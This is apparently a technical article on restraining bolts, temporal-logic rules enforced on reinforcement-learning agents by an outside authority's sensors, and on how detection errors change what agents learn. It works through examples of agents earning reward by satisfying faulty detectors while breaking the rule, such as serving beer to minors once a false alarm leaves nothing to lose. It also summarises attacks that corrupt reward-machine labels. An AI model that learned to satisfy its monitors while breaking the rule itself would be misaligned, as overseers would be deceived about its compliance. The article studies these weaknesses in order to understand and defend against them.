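# Restraining Bolts with Unreliable Sensors: How Detection Errors Change What a Learning Agent Obeys

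## The restraining bolt and its assumption of correct sensing

A restraining bolt is a set of rules about behaviour over time that an outside authority attaches to a learning agent, along with rewards for keeping them. The name comes from the device that limits what a droid can do in *Star Wars*. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a research problem. It considers an authority that did not build the agent, does not know its internals and cares about facts that the agent may be unable to perceive. The authority therefore needs its own sensors. It uses their readings to check whether the agent has kept the rules and rewards it accordingly, so errors in the readings become errors in the feedback the agent learns from.

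### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns to favour those that bring more reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a way of choosing actions. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, usually with a discount factor γ, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent knows S and A but has to learn the transition probabilities and rewards by acting. Every MDP with discounting has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, which is why standard algorithms such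 as Q-learning and Sarsa need no record of the past.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) lacks that convenience. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) defines a POMDP as an ordinary MDP plus a set of observations and a function O that assigns an observation to each state. The agent sees O(s) rather than s. Different states can look the same to it, so the best action may depend on what it saw earlier.

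### Two readings of one world

De Giacomo and colleagues use the running example of a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot's own features are its position, its heading, and the locations of the items and people. It can move, grasp items and deliver them, and it earns a reward for each delivery. It cannot tell guests apart, and it has no memory of who received what. Without a restraining bolt, it learns to bring one item to any person by the shortest path.

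The authority wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. Checking this requires knowing each guest's identity, age and past servings. The robot's features include none of these, so the bolt senses them separately.

Both sets of features come from the same world. A feature is a function that takes the true state of the world and returns a value, such as a coordinate or "true". One set makes up the agent's state, s. The second set, which shares no features with the first, gives truth values to the authority's fluents, the changeable facts that its rules mention. A complete assignment of those values is called a fluent configuration, ℓ. When the robot acts, the world changes, and both s and ℓ change with it. Nobody has to write down how s and ℓ relate. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, the slides for an October 2018 talk (De Giacomo, Favorito and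 colleagues, 2018), gives "None!" as the relationship that the method requires between the two sets.

The authority writes its rules in LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. A trace here is a finite sequence of fluent configurations, one per step. LTLf adds two operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": "next", for what holds at the following step, and "until", for what must hold up to the moment when something else does. "Eventually" and "always" are abbreviations built from these. Let *alcohol* be true at a step when the robot hands over an alcoholic drink, and *minor* be true when the person receiving it is under age. The second half of the party rule is then

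always not (*alcohol* and *minor*).

A richer language, LDLf, also allows regular expressions, which are useful for describing procedures with a fixed order. A bolt is a list of such formulas, each with a reward r that the agent receives when the trace satisfies the formula.

### From a rule to an automaton

A reward of this kind depends on the past. For example, handing a guest a glass of wine may be a breach only if that guest has already had one. The agent's state does not record this history, so the problem is not an MDP as it stands.

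The remedy relies on a standard result in logic that every LTLf or LDLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one fluent configuration at a time and moves to exactly one next state. The automaton is in an accepting state exactly when the trace so far satisfies the formula. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with the alcohol rule alone, which needs only two states.

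```
      any other report                        any report
           +----+                               +----+
           |    |                               |    |
           |    v                               |    v
start --> [ KEPT ] --- alcohol and minor ---> [ BROKEN ]
```

KEPT is accepting. BROKEN is absorbing, meaning that no later event leads out of it, because good conduct afterwards cannot undo the serving. The other half of the party rule needs more states. Each guest has received no drink or one, and no snack or one, which makes four combinations per guest and sixteen for two guests. A second drink or snack for anyone leads to a shared BROKEN state, the seventeenth. Automata can grow much faster than this. *Automata-Theoretic Techniques for Reasoning and Learning in Linear-Time Temporal Logics* (Favorito, 2022), the doctoral thesis of one of the four authors, gives their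 worst-case size as doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

The bolt runs the automaton and passes its current state, q, to the agent as an extra feature. A single integer variable can hold q, and the same variable works for any bolt. The agent never receives ℓ, but it needs q because otherwise the robot could not act differently before and after a guest has had a drink.

Under the general definition, the agent receives r at every step that ends in an accepting state. With the two-state automaton above, a robot that stood still in a corner would therefore receive r repeatedly. The authority can avoid this by adding "and eventually Done" to the formula, where Done is a special fluent that becomes true when the episode ends. This delays the reward until then.

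In the restraining bolt experiments, the agent received some of the reward early to speed up learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, describes the method. Each automaton state gets a potential that is higher the nearer it is to an accepting state, and the agent receives a bonus for moving closer and a penalty for moving away. These bonuses and penalties don't change the optimal policy, but they mean that the bolt's sensors affect the reward at every step, not just at the end.

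### The theorem and its condition

The main theorem of the 2019 paper reduces the problem of an agent under a bolt to a new MDP, built from the agent's MDP and the bolt. The new MDP's states are the pairs (q, s), with one q for each rule if there are several, and its actions are the agent's own. Its reward is the agent's original reward plus the r of every rule whose automaton has just moved into, or stayed in, an accepting state. An optimal policy for the new MDP is also optimal for the original problem, so off-the-shelf algorithms apply directly. The agent's designer only has to add q to the agent's state.

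The definition of the new MDP comes with a condition: the automaton states "are progressed correctly by the environment". Written out, this means

q′ = δ(q, ℓ′),

where δ is the automaton's transition function, a prime marks the value at the next step, and ℓ′ contains the fluents as they really are. Correct sensing is a premise here. The paper has no error rate and no sensor model, and since it defines a feature as a function of the true world state, random noise has no place in it at all. Systematic error is another matter. A detector that takes the same tall fifteen-year-old for an adult every time is still a function of the world state, and the theorem applies to it without alteration, except that the rule it concerns is now a rule about reports. Reward machines, close relatives of the bolt that pay rewards on an automaton's transitions, depend on correct event reports in the same way.

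Correct sensing also includes correct timing. Favorito lists simultaneous sampling of the agent's features and the fluents among the work's strongest assumptions, and says it makes the "next" operator very hard to use in a bolt. Suppose the bolt's camera needs a second to recognise a face, and by then someone else is holding the glass. *Alcohol* is true at one step and *minor* at the following one, so the two never hold together and the automaton stays in KEPT, although each detector identified its fact correctly. Favorito proposes a "clock", an additional device that selects which fluent configurations the bolt reads, but leaves it for future work.

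### The step that drops the fluents

Even with perfect sensors, one step in the proof deserves a closer look. The joint process runs over triples (q, s, ℓ), and the value of a policy that picks action a satisfies the Bellman equation

v(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) · [R + γ v(q′, s′, ℓ′)],

where the sum runs over everything that can happen next. The theorem needs v to be independent of ℓ, since the agent cannot see ℓ. The authors argue that q′ follows from q and ℓ′, that the old ℓ is therefore unnecessary, and that one may write P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a) in its place. From there the rest is routine.

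The premise is true but it does not carry the conclusion. Splitting the probability into its parts gives

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = [q′ = δ(q, ℓ′)] · P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a),

where the bracket is 1 if the automaton makes that move and 0 if it does not. The argument about q′ removes ℓ from the bracket. It leaves the second factor alone, and there ℓ remains: the authors' own transition function takes the agent's state, the fluents and the action as inputs. The theorem is safe under an additional condition, that once q, s and a are fixed, the current fluents make no difference to the probabilities of the next q and s. The paper notes that one can always enlarge the set of fluents until the joint process is Markov. That is so, but each fluent added for that purpose is one more that the proof goes on to drop.

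For example, suppose a different guest comes to a party each evening and is a minor with probability p. The robot has one beer to offer. Serving it gives a reward of d, and the bolt adds a reward of r at the end of the evening if the rule hasn't been broken. (q, s) is the same whether the guest is a minor or an adult, so the robot has to choose one action for both. Serving gives d + (1 − p)r on average and refusing gives r, so serving is better whenever d exceeds p·r. With d = 1, r = 3 and p = 0.2, serving averages 3.4 and refusing gives 3. The robot therefore serves everyone, and on one evening in five it gives beer to a minor even though every sensor works perfectly. A robot that could see the guest's age would serve only adults and average 3.8.

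So far the robot has found the best policy available to it. That changes if the minors always start the evening in the children's room. Because the robot observes people's locations, a policy with memory could refuse exactly those guests and earn the full 3.8. De Giacomo and colleagues define the problem to allow such policies, which may use the whole history of q and s. The theorem, however, limits the search to policies that use only the current pair, and the best of these earns 3.4. The process is now a POMDP whose state is the triple and whose observation function deletes ℓ. Favorito distinguishes bolts from POMDPs because the fluents remain visible and the agent simply does not use them. But the fluents are visible to the bolt, and for the agent the distinction matters only as long as q and s contain everything about the fluents that affects what comes next.

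In the authors' party example, the agent's state s and the automaton's state together probably hold enough information to predict the next step. The guests sit at tables in predefined positions, so if the same people keep the same seats, location indicates age, and the automaton records the servings. In the authors' version of the video game Breakout, some of the information is missing. The agent sees the paddle and the ball, the fluents are the bricks, and the rule is to clear the columns from left to right. Whether the ball rebounds at the next step depends on whether a particular brick is still standing, which neither s nor an automaton that tracks completed columns records. The agents still learned to follow the rule, within five minutes on a 4-by-6 wall when they could also shoot, and within an hour on a 4-by-5 wall when they could only move the paddle. The missing information puts optimality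 in doubt, and the experiments did not test for that. The authors chose time limits long enough for the agents to find a policy that followed the rule, and say that this policy was in general not the best one.

The 2018 version held that an optimal policy is guaranteed to satisfy the rules. The 2019 paper says that the agent conforms "as much as possible", with no guarantee during or after training, because an authority can write rules that the agent is unable to keep. The slides by De Giacomo and colleagues go too far in adding that if the agent fails to comply, no policy could have complied. In the beer example, a robot that never serves beer always keeps the rule, but the learner doesn't choose this policy because r is too small. With r above 5, it would refuse everyone. The 2019 paper does say that scaling the bolt's rewards requires knowing the rough size of the agent's ordinary rewards,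 but it leaves the choice of scale out of scope.

### How the party robot knew anyone's age

In the party experiment, the bolt read the guests' ages from a simulator. De Giacomo and colleagues separate learning in simulation from execution in the real world, and assume real sensors for execution and matching "virtual sensors" for learning. During learning, the simulator sends its current state to the bolt, which evaluates the formulas on it. The experiment used an abstract simulator modelled on the RoboCup@Home competition for household robots, with two guests, two kinds of drinks and two kinds of snacks, for four deliveries in all. After about a minute of simulation, the agent settled on a policy that satisfied the whole rule.

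The authors report no trial with a physical robot and real guests. A footnote suggests that, in that case, a service such as Microsoft's Face API, which analyses photographs of faces, could supply the bolt with the information. This is reasonable, but it replaces a stored fact with an estimate. De Carolis, D'Errico and Macchiarulo used a physical robot, a Pepper, to give people advice on nutrition, and their software had to estimate the age and gender of whoever stood in the robot's field of view. A bolt on such a robot would have to rely on those estimates. *Noisy Restraining Bolt* (2021) starts from this situation, with binary classifiers that estimate whether each fluent holds.

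### Misses and false alarms

A detector for *minor* can go wrong in two ways. In a miss, the guest is a minor and the detector does not report it. In a false alarm, it reports a minor and the guest is an adult. Sensitivity is the share of actual minors that the detector reports, and specificity is the share of adults that it correctly leaves unreported. The miss rate is 1 minus the sensitivity; the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. Here are invented figures for 100 guests, 20 of them minors, and a detector with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95:

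| | Reported as a minor | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Minor (20) | 18 | 2 misses |
| Adult (80) | 4 false alarms | 76 |

Of the 22 guests reported as minors, 4 (18%) are adults. This share is higher than the 5% false-alarm rate because adults far outnumber minors at the party.

A detection error affects the automaton when the robot is serving beer, but not when it is serving lemonade. With beer, a miss leaves the automaton in KEPT even though the rule has been broken, so the robot has detected compliance without true compliance and collects the reward. A false alarm sends the automaton to BROKEN, where it stays for the rest of the episode, and the robot loses the reward even though the serving was legal.

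The rule mentions two fluents, and the detector for *alcohol* also makes errors. If it catches 95% of alcoholic drinks, and its errors are independent of those about age, the bolt detects a forbidden serving with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is lower than either detector's rate alone. Identity errors are more awkward because a single mistake can cause both a false alarm and a miss. If the bolt mistakes Anna for Ben when she accepts a glass of juice, it records a drink for Ben and none for Anna. Under the rule of exactly one drink each, Anna can then have a second without penalty, and Ben's first will count as a violation.

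## What the agent learns to obey when fluents are misdetected

An agent under a restraining bolt can still learn well when the detectors are faulty. It learns to collect the reward that the bolt gives when the detectors' reports satisfy the rule. How far its behaviour departs from the rule itself depends a good deal on the rule's form and on how long the agent operates under it.

### The theorem over detected fluents

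A detector's report is itself a feature of the world in the sense of De Giacomo and colleagues, provided the world state includes the camera and the light in the room. The authority can therefore write the detectors' reports, ℓ̂, wherever the theorem has the fluents ℓ. The automaton then follows

q̂′ = δ(q̂, ℓ̂′),

and the condition about correct progress comes to mean only that the bolt applies δ without mistakes to whatever the detectors report. Any working computer meets that condition.

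The proof also allows random detection errors. Features are defined as deterministic, but the proof doesn't rely on this. It uses a probability distribution over the next agent state and the next fluent configuration, and a detector that mistakes 5% of adults for minors only changes those probabilities. The true fluents can stay in the model alongside the reported ones, as extra fluents that affect what happens in the world but that no formula mentions and no reward depends on. The theorem still needs the additional condition from the previous section, which is harder to meet when the model contains more facts that the agent cannot see.

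With reward machines, too, the output of the labelling function determines the rewards, as described in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024).

Suppose the bolt pays r once, at the end of an episode, and let G(π) be the ordinary reward that the agent can expect from policy π. The agent learns to maximise

V̂(π) = G(π) + r · P(the reports satisfy the rule),

whereas the authority wanted it to maximise

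V(π) = G(π) + r · P(the fluents satisfy the rule).

The theorem does not relate the two probabilities. In the earlier example, the robot has one beer to offer, earns a reward of 1 for serving it, and faces a guest who is a minor with probability 0.2. With perfect sensors and r = 6, the robot refuses everyone, since refusing is worth 6 and serving is worth 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8. If the camera's lens cap is left on, the detector never reports a minor, so serving is worth 7 and refusing is still worth 6. The robot then serves everyone. This policy is optimal, as the theorem guarantees, and no increase in r will change it, because the robot now receives r whether it serves or refuses.

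A link between detected and true compliance has to come from outside the theorem. Let e(π) be the probability that, under policy π, the reports and the fluents lead to different verdicts on the rule. V and V̂ then differ by at most r · e(π). If π̂ is the policy that the agent learns and π* is the best one available to it by the authority's standard, it follows that

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ r · (e(π*) + e(π̂)).

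So accurate verdicts guarantee a nearly optimal result, with two qualifications. First, the relevant error rate is the one under the learned policy, and a policy that gets more reward when the detector errs will tend to bring about situations where the detector errs. Second, e concerns the verdict on a whole episode, so a detector with a tiny error rate per report can still have a large e, as the arithmetic below shows.

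All this assumes that the detectors make errors while the agent is learning, and the bolt's agent learns from a simulator's virtual sensors. If these sensors make the same mistakes as the real ones, the agent learns the rule about reports. If they read the guests' ages directly from the simulator, the agent learns the rule about fluents, and at the party it acts on an automaton state q that is sometimes wrong. The theorem covers the simulator in both cases, but it covers the party only if the virtual sensors reproduce the real ones' mistakes, because otherwise the agent has never trained with a wrong q.

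### One error under four rules

How long an error lasts depends on the automaton. Four simple rules for the party robot show the range:

- **Never a.** The robot never serves alcohol to a minor. The automaton starts in KEPT, and a reported violation moves it to BROKEN.
- **Eventually a.** At some point the robot returns its tray to the kitchen. The automaton starts in PENDING, and a reported return moves it to MET.
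- **Whenever a, later b.** After any spill, the robot mops the floor. The automaton goes from CLEAR to OWED at a spill and back at a mopping. (A spill and a mopping never happen at the same step.)
- **Exactly one a.** A guest gets one drink. The automaton counts NONE, ONE, TOO MANY.

BROKEN, MET and TOO MANY are absorbing. The table follows a single error through each rule, with every other report correct.

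| Rule | Error | Automaton state | Correct state | Is the error permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never a | Miss | KEPT | BROKEN | No. The next reported a moves the automaton to BROKEN. |
| Never a | False alarm | BROKEN | KEPT | **Yes**, BROKEN is absorbing. |
| Eventually a | Miss | PENDING | MET | No. The robot can do a again. |
| Eventually a | False alarm | MET | PENDING | **Yes**, MET is absorbing. |
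| Whenever a, later b | Miss of a, or false alarm of b | CLEAR | OWED | No. The next reported a or b corrects it. |
| Whenever a, later b | False alarm of a, or miss of b | OWED | CLEAR | No. The next reported a or b corrects it. |
| Exactly one a | Miss of the first a | NONE | ONE | Not absorbing, but the count stays one too low. |
| Exactly one a | False alarm before any a | ONE | NONE | Not absorbing, but the count stays one too high. |
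| Exactly one a | False alarm after one a | TOO MANY | ONE | **Yes**, TOO MANY is absorbing. |

"Permanent" here means that the automaton cannot leave the state. The verdict may still become true, for example if the robot breaks the "never" rule after a false alarm has put the automaton in BROKEN.

Some errors are permanent. A robot that has kept the rule loses the reward after a false BROKEN or TOO MANY. A false MET rewards a robot that has done nothing, so it has no reason to move the tray later and leaves it where it is.

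Errors that the automaton can recover from can still do harm, because the episode may end before it recovers. If a robot spills a drink just before closing time and its sensors don't detect the spill, the automaton is still in CLEAR at the end of the evening, and the robot collects the reward even though the floor is wet.

Of the four rules, the counting rule, "exactly one a", is the worst affected by detection errors. Suppose the robot serves Anna her drink and the detector misses it. The automaton stays in NONE, but the bolt gives a reward only in ONE. To get the reward, the robot has to serve Anna again, and the reports then show perfect compliance even though she has had two drinks. Under "eventually a", the same miss only causes a second trip to the kitchen. If the detector instead reports a drink before the robot has served one, the robot does best under the counting rule by not serving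 that guest at all. In both cases, only an error in the other direction can correct the count.

All three permanent errors in the table are false alarms, but this partly reflects how the rules are worded. For a medicine cabinet, an authority might instead write "always *closed*". If the detector for *closed* then misses a single report, the automaton moves to BROKEN. Either kind of error is permanent if it triggers a transition into an absorbing state.

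### How false alarms add up

If each step carries a probability f of a false alarm, and errors at different steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in T steps is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

With f = 0.01 and T = 100, this probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, so a detector with 99% specificity falsely flags a compliant agent in nearly two out of three episodes. The probability is about 10% after 10 steps and over 99% after 500. To keep it at 5% over 100 steps, the authority would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

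T counts only the steps at which a false alarm would move the automaton, such as servings of beer but not of lemonade. With the 5% false-alarm rate from the previous section's example, a robot that serves beer to 20 adults has a 64% chance of a false BROKEN by the end of the evening. This figure assumes that errors are independent. If the detector makes the same mistake about the same guest each time, serving that guest ten times is not ten separate risks. A later section covers that case.

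Under a "never" rule, each further violation gives the detector another chance to register one, so an agent that repeatedly breaks the rule becomes steadily less likely to end in KEPT. Over time, the verdict therefore becomes more reliable for agents that break the rule often, but less reliable for agents that obey it, because false alarms accumulate.

False alarms also weaken the incentive to obey. In the 100-step example, an agent that never breaks the rule collects r in only 37% of episodes, so a nominal reward of 6 has an expected value of about 2.2 at the start of an episode. This value rises as the episode goes on without a false alarm, because fewer steps remain in which one could occur.

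### Nothing left to lose

Once a misdetection wrongly puts the automaton in BROKEN, the bolt gives no reward for this rule whatever the agent does. The r term is then zero for every policy, so the agent does best by maximising its ordinary reward as if the rule did not exist.

Suppose the children at the party sit at their own table, so that the robot can tell from its own features where the minors are. While q is KEPT, the robot refuses them beer, because the bolt's reward is worth more than one delivery. When q is BROKEN, refusing loses a delivery and protects no reward, so the robot serves them. It can learn both behaviors because it observes q. A false alarm over an adult's beer thus leads to real violations at the children's table. With f = 0.01 per step, false alarms alone would put the automaton in BROKEN for an average of about 37 of the robot's 100 steps.

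The same thing happens after a real violation, and it is a known drawback of rules with an absorbing failure state. With perfect sensors, only agents that have broken the rule enter that state, but imperfect sensors also put obedient agents there.

In the experiments by De Giacomo and colleagues, agents had little opportunity to learn such behaviour. The training program reset the episode when the automaton reached a state that satisfied the formula, when no formula could still be satisfied, or when the agent had used up its allotted actions. With a single rule, an agent never acted after BROKEN during training, so it learned neither to exploit that state nor to behave well in it. At a real party there is no reset, and what the robot does after a false alarm depends on the values its learning algorithm left for situations it never practised. With several rules in the bolt, training continues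 as long as one of them can still be satisfied, so the agent does learn what to do when the others no longer matter.

An authority could stop the robot whenever the automaton reaches BROKEN. This prevents the later violations, but at the error rate above it also shuts down a robot that has broken no rule on 63% of evenings.

Dividing the rule into separate formulas limits the damage from a false detection. If the authority writes the whole party rule as one formula, all violations lead to the same BROKEN state, so a false report that Ben has taken a second snack also releases the robot from the ban on serving alcohol to minors. If each prohibition for each guest has its own formula and reward, a false report cancels only that prohibition for that guest. However, the robot then earns some reward for partial compliance, so it may gain more by breaking one part of the rule and keeping the rest.

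### Nodari's attacks on an agent's labels

The first experiments to corrupt such reports deliberately appeared in Nodari's (2023) master's thesis at the University of Brescia, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*. Nodari considered an attacker who can alter the reported events between the labelling function and the reward machine but cannot interfere with training. Nodari regarded the labelling function as the natural target because it may well run as a separate program from the agent, or on a separate server. Restraining bolts are designed with this separation.

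Nodari used three small grid worlds with the same map, in which a hallway connects three rooms and the agent sees only the room it is in. The state of the reward machine is its memory of everything else. In Cookie World, the agent presses a button in one room, a cookie appears in one of the other two, and the agent must find and eat it. In Keys World, it collects two keys, one at a time, and opens two doors to reach a goal. In Symbol World, it reads an instruction in one room and fetches the matching symbol from another; fetching the wrong one ends the episode with a reward of −1. One move in ten has a random outcome.

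For each world, Nodari trained twenty agents on correct labels. Ten used a version of deep Q-learning for reward machines, and the other ten used the same method with extra rewards for progress through the machine, similar to the early rewards in the bolt experiments. Each test ran an agent for 1,000 episodes of at most 500 steps. In Keys World, only one of the ten agents without extra rewards had learned a usable policy, so all the results for that group come from a single agent. With correct labels, every agent tested succeeded every time.

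In the simplest attacks, a program altered the reported events at random steps, either deleting some or all of them ("blinding") or replacing them with arbitrary ones ("hallucination"). These random alterations are also a fair model of an ordinary faulty sensor. The table gives the share of failed episodes for agents without the extra rewards.

| Random alteration | Cookie World | Keys World (one agent) | Symbol World |
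|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions at 10% of steps | 1.5% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Deletions at 50% of steps | 11.7% | 59.1% | 0% |
| False events at 10% of steps | 15.8% | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| False events at 50% of steps | 54.8% | 80.9% | 7.1% |

In all three worlds, false events did more harm than deletions at the same rate. This fits the pattern of the four rules, since an agent can often repeat an action that went unreported but cannot easily undo a false report. In Nodari's simplified Cookie World, for example, if the machine receives a false report that the agent has pressed the button, the agent looks for a cookie that does not exist and never returns to the button.

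There were few failures in Symbol World, and all those under false events ended with a reward of −1, which means the agent had fetched the wrong symbol rather than run out of time. Nodari attributes these failures to a false event that came at the right moment and replaced the instruction. The agent then carried out the wrong task competently, and further noise made no difference because the machine had already changed state.

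Nodari also tested targeted deletions. The attack program first observed the labels and chose an event to delete, preferring events that appeared in most episodes, then those that appeared early, then rare ones. When it deleted every instance of that event, Cookie World agents failed in 80% of episodes, the Keys World agent in 100% and Symbol World agents in 70%. However, these attacks altered between 89% and 100% of the labels. The target was always a label containing only the number of an empty room, and an agent that didn't receive it tended to stay where it was, producing the same label repeatedly.

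Deleting the reports that trigger a particular transition of the machine required far less tampering, but the attacker must know the machine's current state. In Cookie World, the program hid the report that the agent had pressed the button. When it hid only the first uninterrupted run of these reports, no agent failed, because the agent could press the button again. When it hid every such report, all the agents failed. An agent in this task can therefore recover from a single miss, but not from a detector that always misses the same event.

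Relative to the number of labels changed, the most harmful deletions were in Keys World. The agent failed in 66.4% of episodes although the program had altered only 0.19% of the labels. A failed episode lasts 500 steps, so each failure involved one or two missing reports. This is statistically the weakest figure in the thesis because it describes only one agent. The ten Keys World agents trained with extra rewards failed in at most 4.3% of episodes under the same kind of brief deletion. They were no safer against random deletions, failing in 63.6% of episodes at the 50% level, and they still failed in 57.3% when every instance of the target was hidden. Whether an agent recovers from a miss therefore depends on its policy as well as on the automaton.

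These results cover agents that learn with correct sensor reports and then act on faulty ones. They do not show an agent learning to satisfy the reports while breaking the rule. None of the tasks included a prohibition that the agent could gain by breaking, so a failure in the thesis means that the agent left a task unfinished or did it wrong. The agents were small even for 2023, with networks of five layers of 64 units.

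### Later tests of the same weakness

In the most direct follow-up, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) trained agents with noisy sensors from the start and had them learn the reward machine itself from the noisy labels. One of the methods they compared, ISA, treats every label as correct. With perfect sensors, it performed well on the office errands, such as fetching coffee and taking it to an office. With sensor accuracy at 90% or 80%, its performance fell substantially, and it no longer converged on the hardest errand, visiting four locations in order, even though only the sensor for the first required event was noisy. ISA used the faulty labels both to construct its machine and to track its position in it, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. A restraining bolt is exposed only to the tracking errors,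 because its authority writes the automaton by hand.

Parac and colleagues also tested how false alarms accumulate, using the coffee errand. A correct machine written by hand has a direct transition from the start to the accepting state, taken when coffee and office are reported at the same step. They made all the relevant sensors noisy and let the agent keep a probability for each machine state. Every step then added a little to the probability of the accepting state, whether or not the agent had fetched anything. The program ended an episode as soon as the accepting and rejecting states together reached a probability of one half, so some episodes could end before the errand was done. A machine that had been learned from the noisy data performed better than the correct one, and probability built up more slowly at its accepting state. This is a single task, but it suggests that an authority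 with noisy detectors should be cautious about letting one step's reports permanently decide a rule.

Agents also had more trouble with longer tasks. With 80% accurate sensors, they learned sequences of up to three locations well, but did somewhat worse at four and much worse at five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of error-free examples, since the chance of detecting a whole sequence correctly falls exponentially with its length. If each of five events has an independent 80% chance of being reported correctly, all five are reported correctly only 33% of the time.

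They did not repeat the targeted deletions, so their work neither confirms nor corrects the 66.4% figure. Their method also requires the learner to know for certain whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance from a human supervisor's judgment. When the labels and the known outcome disagree too often, the learner revises its machine. A restraining bolt usually lacks such certain knowledge of the outcome. An authority that uses the same detectors to judge the outcome has nothing independent to compare the labels with, so the records of a robot that has learned to satisfy faulty detectors will look the same as those of one that keeps the rule.

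## Charging the agent for low-confidence detections

The detectors described so far report only whether a fluent holds. Most image classifiers give a score between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimate of the probability that the fluent holds. *Perfect Observability is a Myth* (Verma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses this score to adjust the reward a restraining bolt gives. An agent gets the full reward for satisfying a rule when the detection is confident, and less when it is uncertain.

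In their example, a hospital guard works alongside a patrol robot and wants it to skip safety checks on people with high security clearance. The robot has no access to clearances. The guard has to recognise people on camera feeds, where someone may be blurred or partly hidden.

This is a short paper with few experiments. The CV of its first author, Verma, lists it under "Other projects" rather than with the publications.

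### Three bands of confidence

The bolt has one binary classifier for each fluent. The classifier takes the bolt's observation, which may be an image, and returns a score. Two cut-offs, 0.5 and 0.9, divide the scores into three bands:

| Score | Interpretation | Value used by the automaton | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Present, high confidence | True | None |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | Present, low confidence | True | A fixed cost, c |
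| Below 0.5 | Absent | False | None |

At every step, the bolt does the following:

1. It sets each fluent to true or false, using only the 0.5 cut-off.
2. It finds the edge out of the current automaton state that matches these values.
3. It subtracts c for every fluent on that edge with a score from 0.5 to 0.9.
4. It adds the rule's reward, r, if the edge leads to a terminal state.
5. It gives the agent the total and the new automaton state.

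Suppose the party robot has to bring Anna a glass of water at some point, with r = 10 and c = 3. If the bolt scores the water at 0.95 and Anna's identity at 0.7, the automaton moves and the robot receives 7. If both scores are 0.7, it receives 4. If Anna's score is 0.45, the automaton doesn't move and the robot has to try again.

Verma and colleagues usually set the penalty for each uncertain fluent below the terminal reward, so that a success detected with low confidence still earns a positive reward. But the penalties add up, and their total can exceed the terminal reward when a rule has many fluents. With four uncertain fluents on one edge, the robot in this example would receive a net reward of −2 for succeeding.

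The bolt can calculate the reward for a transition by checking the confidence score of each required fluent once, without changing the automaton. It could instead build the confidence levels into the automaton by splitting each edge that requires a fluent into two, one for high confidence and one for low. An edge that requires n fluents would then become 2ⁿ edges, which is 4 for two fluents and 1,024 for ten. These extra edges are unnecessary because they would all connect the same two states and differ only in their reward, which depends only on the current scores.

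The lower cut-off lets the bolt use events that it detects only weakly. In Parac and colleagues' coffee errand, which used a single cut-off and sensors that were 80% reliable, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every event, so the agent could not learn a reward machine. One of the classifiers in the 2021 experiments never scored above 0.87, so a bolt that required 0.9 would never have registered its fluent.

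Verma and colleagues also claim an advantage that the original bolt already had. They write that the 2019 method needs a complete model of the world in the bolt's vocabulary, whereas theirs needs only the fluents in the rules. But De Giacomo and colleagues state that the bolt has no explicit model of the world's dynamics, and that only the fluents in its formulas play an active part. The new parts of the 2021 method are its use of scores and images. The agent's neural network extracts features from an image, then combines them with the automaton state to choose an action.

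### The gridworld and Breakout experiments

The first test was a 6-by-6 gridworld with a green goal square. The agent could step forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. It lost 1.5 at each step and gained 100 at the goal. The authors trained seven image classifiers: one for the edge of the grid, one each for the top-right and bottom-left corners, and four for the direction the agent faced. The gridworld rules used only the edge and corner classifiers.

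The second test was the Atari game Breakout, with a reward of 1 for each brick and a rule that the agent must eventually clear the left column. The authors used three standard learning algorithms, A2C, PPO and DQN, but did not use all three on every rule.

| Rule | Algorithm | Average return | Highest possible return | Average steps to goal | Training frames | Followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
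| Always stay on the edge | PPO | 79.48 | 94 | 90 | 25,000 | Yes |
| | A2C | 63.64 | 94 | 75 | 80,000 | Yes |
| | DQN | 74.42 | 92 | 82 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Never enter the top-right corner | A2C | 80.71 | 82 | 60 | 50,000 | Yes |
| | DQN | 79 | 82 | 59 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Visit the top-right corner only once | PPO | 77.78 | 92 | 87.13 | 133,000 | Yes |
| | A2C | 74.54 | 92 | 104.2 | 165,000 | Yes |
| Visit one of the two corners, not both, only once | A2C | 78.42 | 92 | 78 | 20,000 | Yes |
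| Breakout: clear the left column | DQN | −240 | Not given | 2,900 | 2.8 million | **No** |

The authors decided whether an agent had followed a rule by inspecting its behaviour themselves. One merit of this method is that their judgment did not depend on the classifiers under test. However, they don't report how many episodes they watched or a violation rate. The simulator has the agent's exact position at every step, so a short program could have counted the violations.

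The returns don't fit the stated rewards. Sixty steps at a penalty of 1.5 each subtract 90 points from the 100 for reaching the goal, leaving 10. The bolt would have had to add about 70 to bring the A2C agent's return to 80.71 under the "never" rule, but then an agent that took a shorter route would have earned far more than 82, the stated maximum. The step counts also seem high for a grid where opposite corners are ten moves apart. Perhaps the real step penalty was smaller, or the steps and returns come from different runs. Either way, we can't tell from these figures how much the confidence costs reduced the agents' returns.

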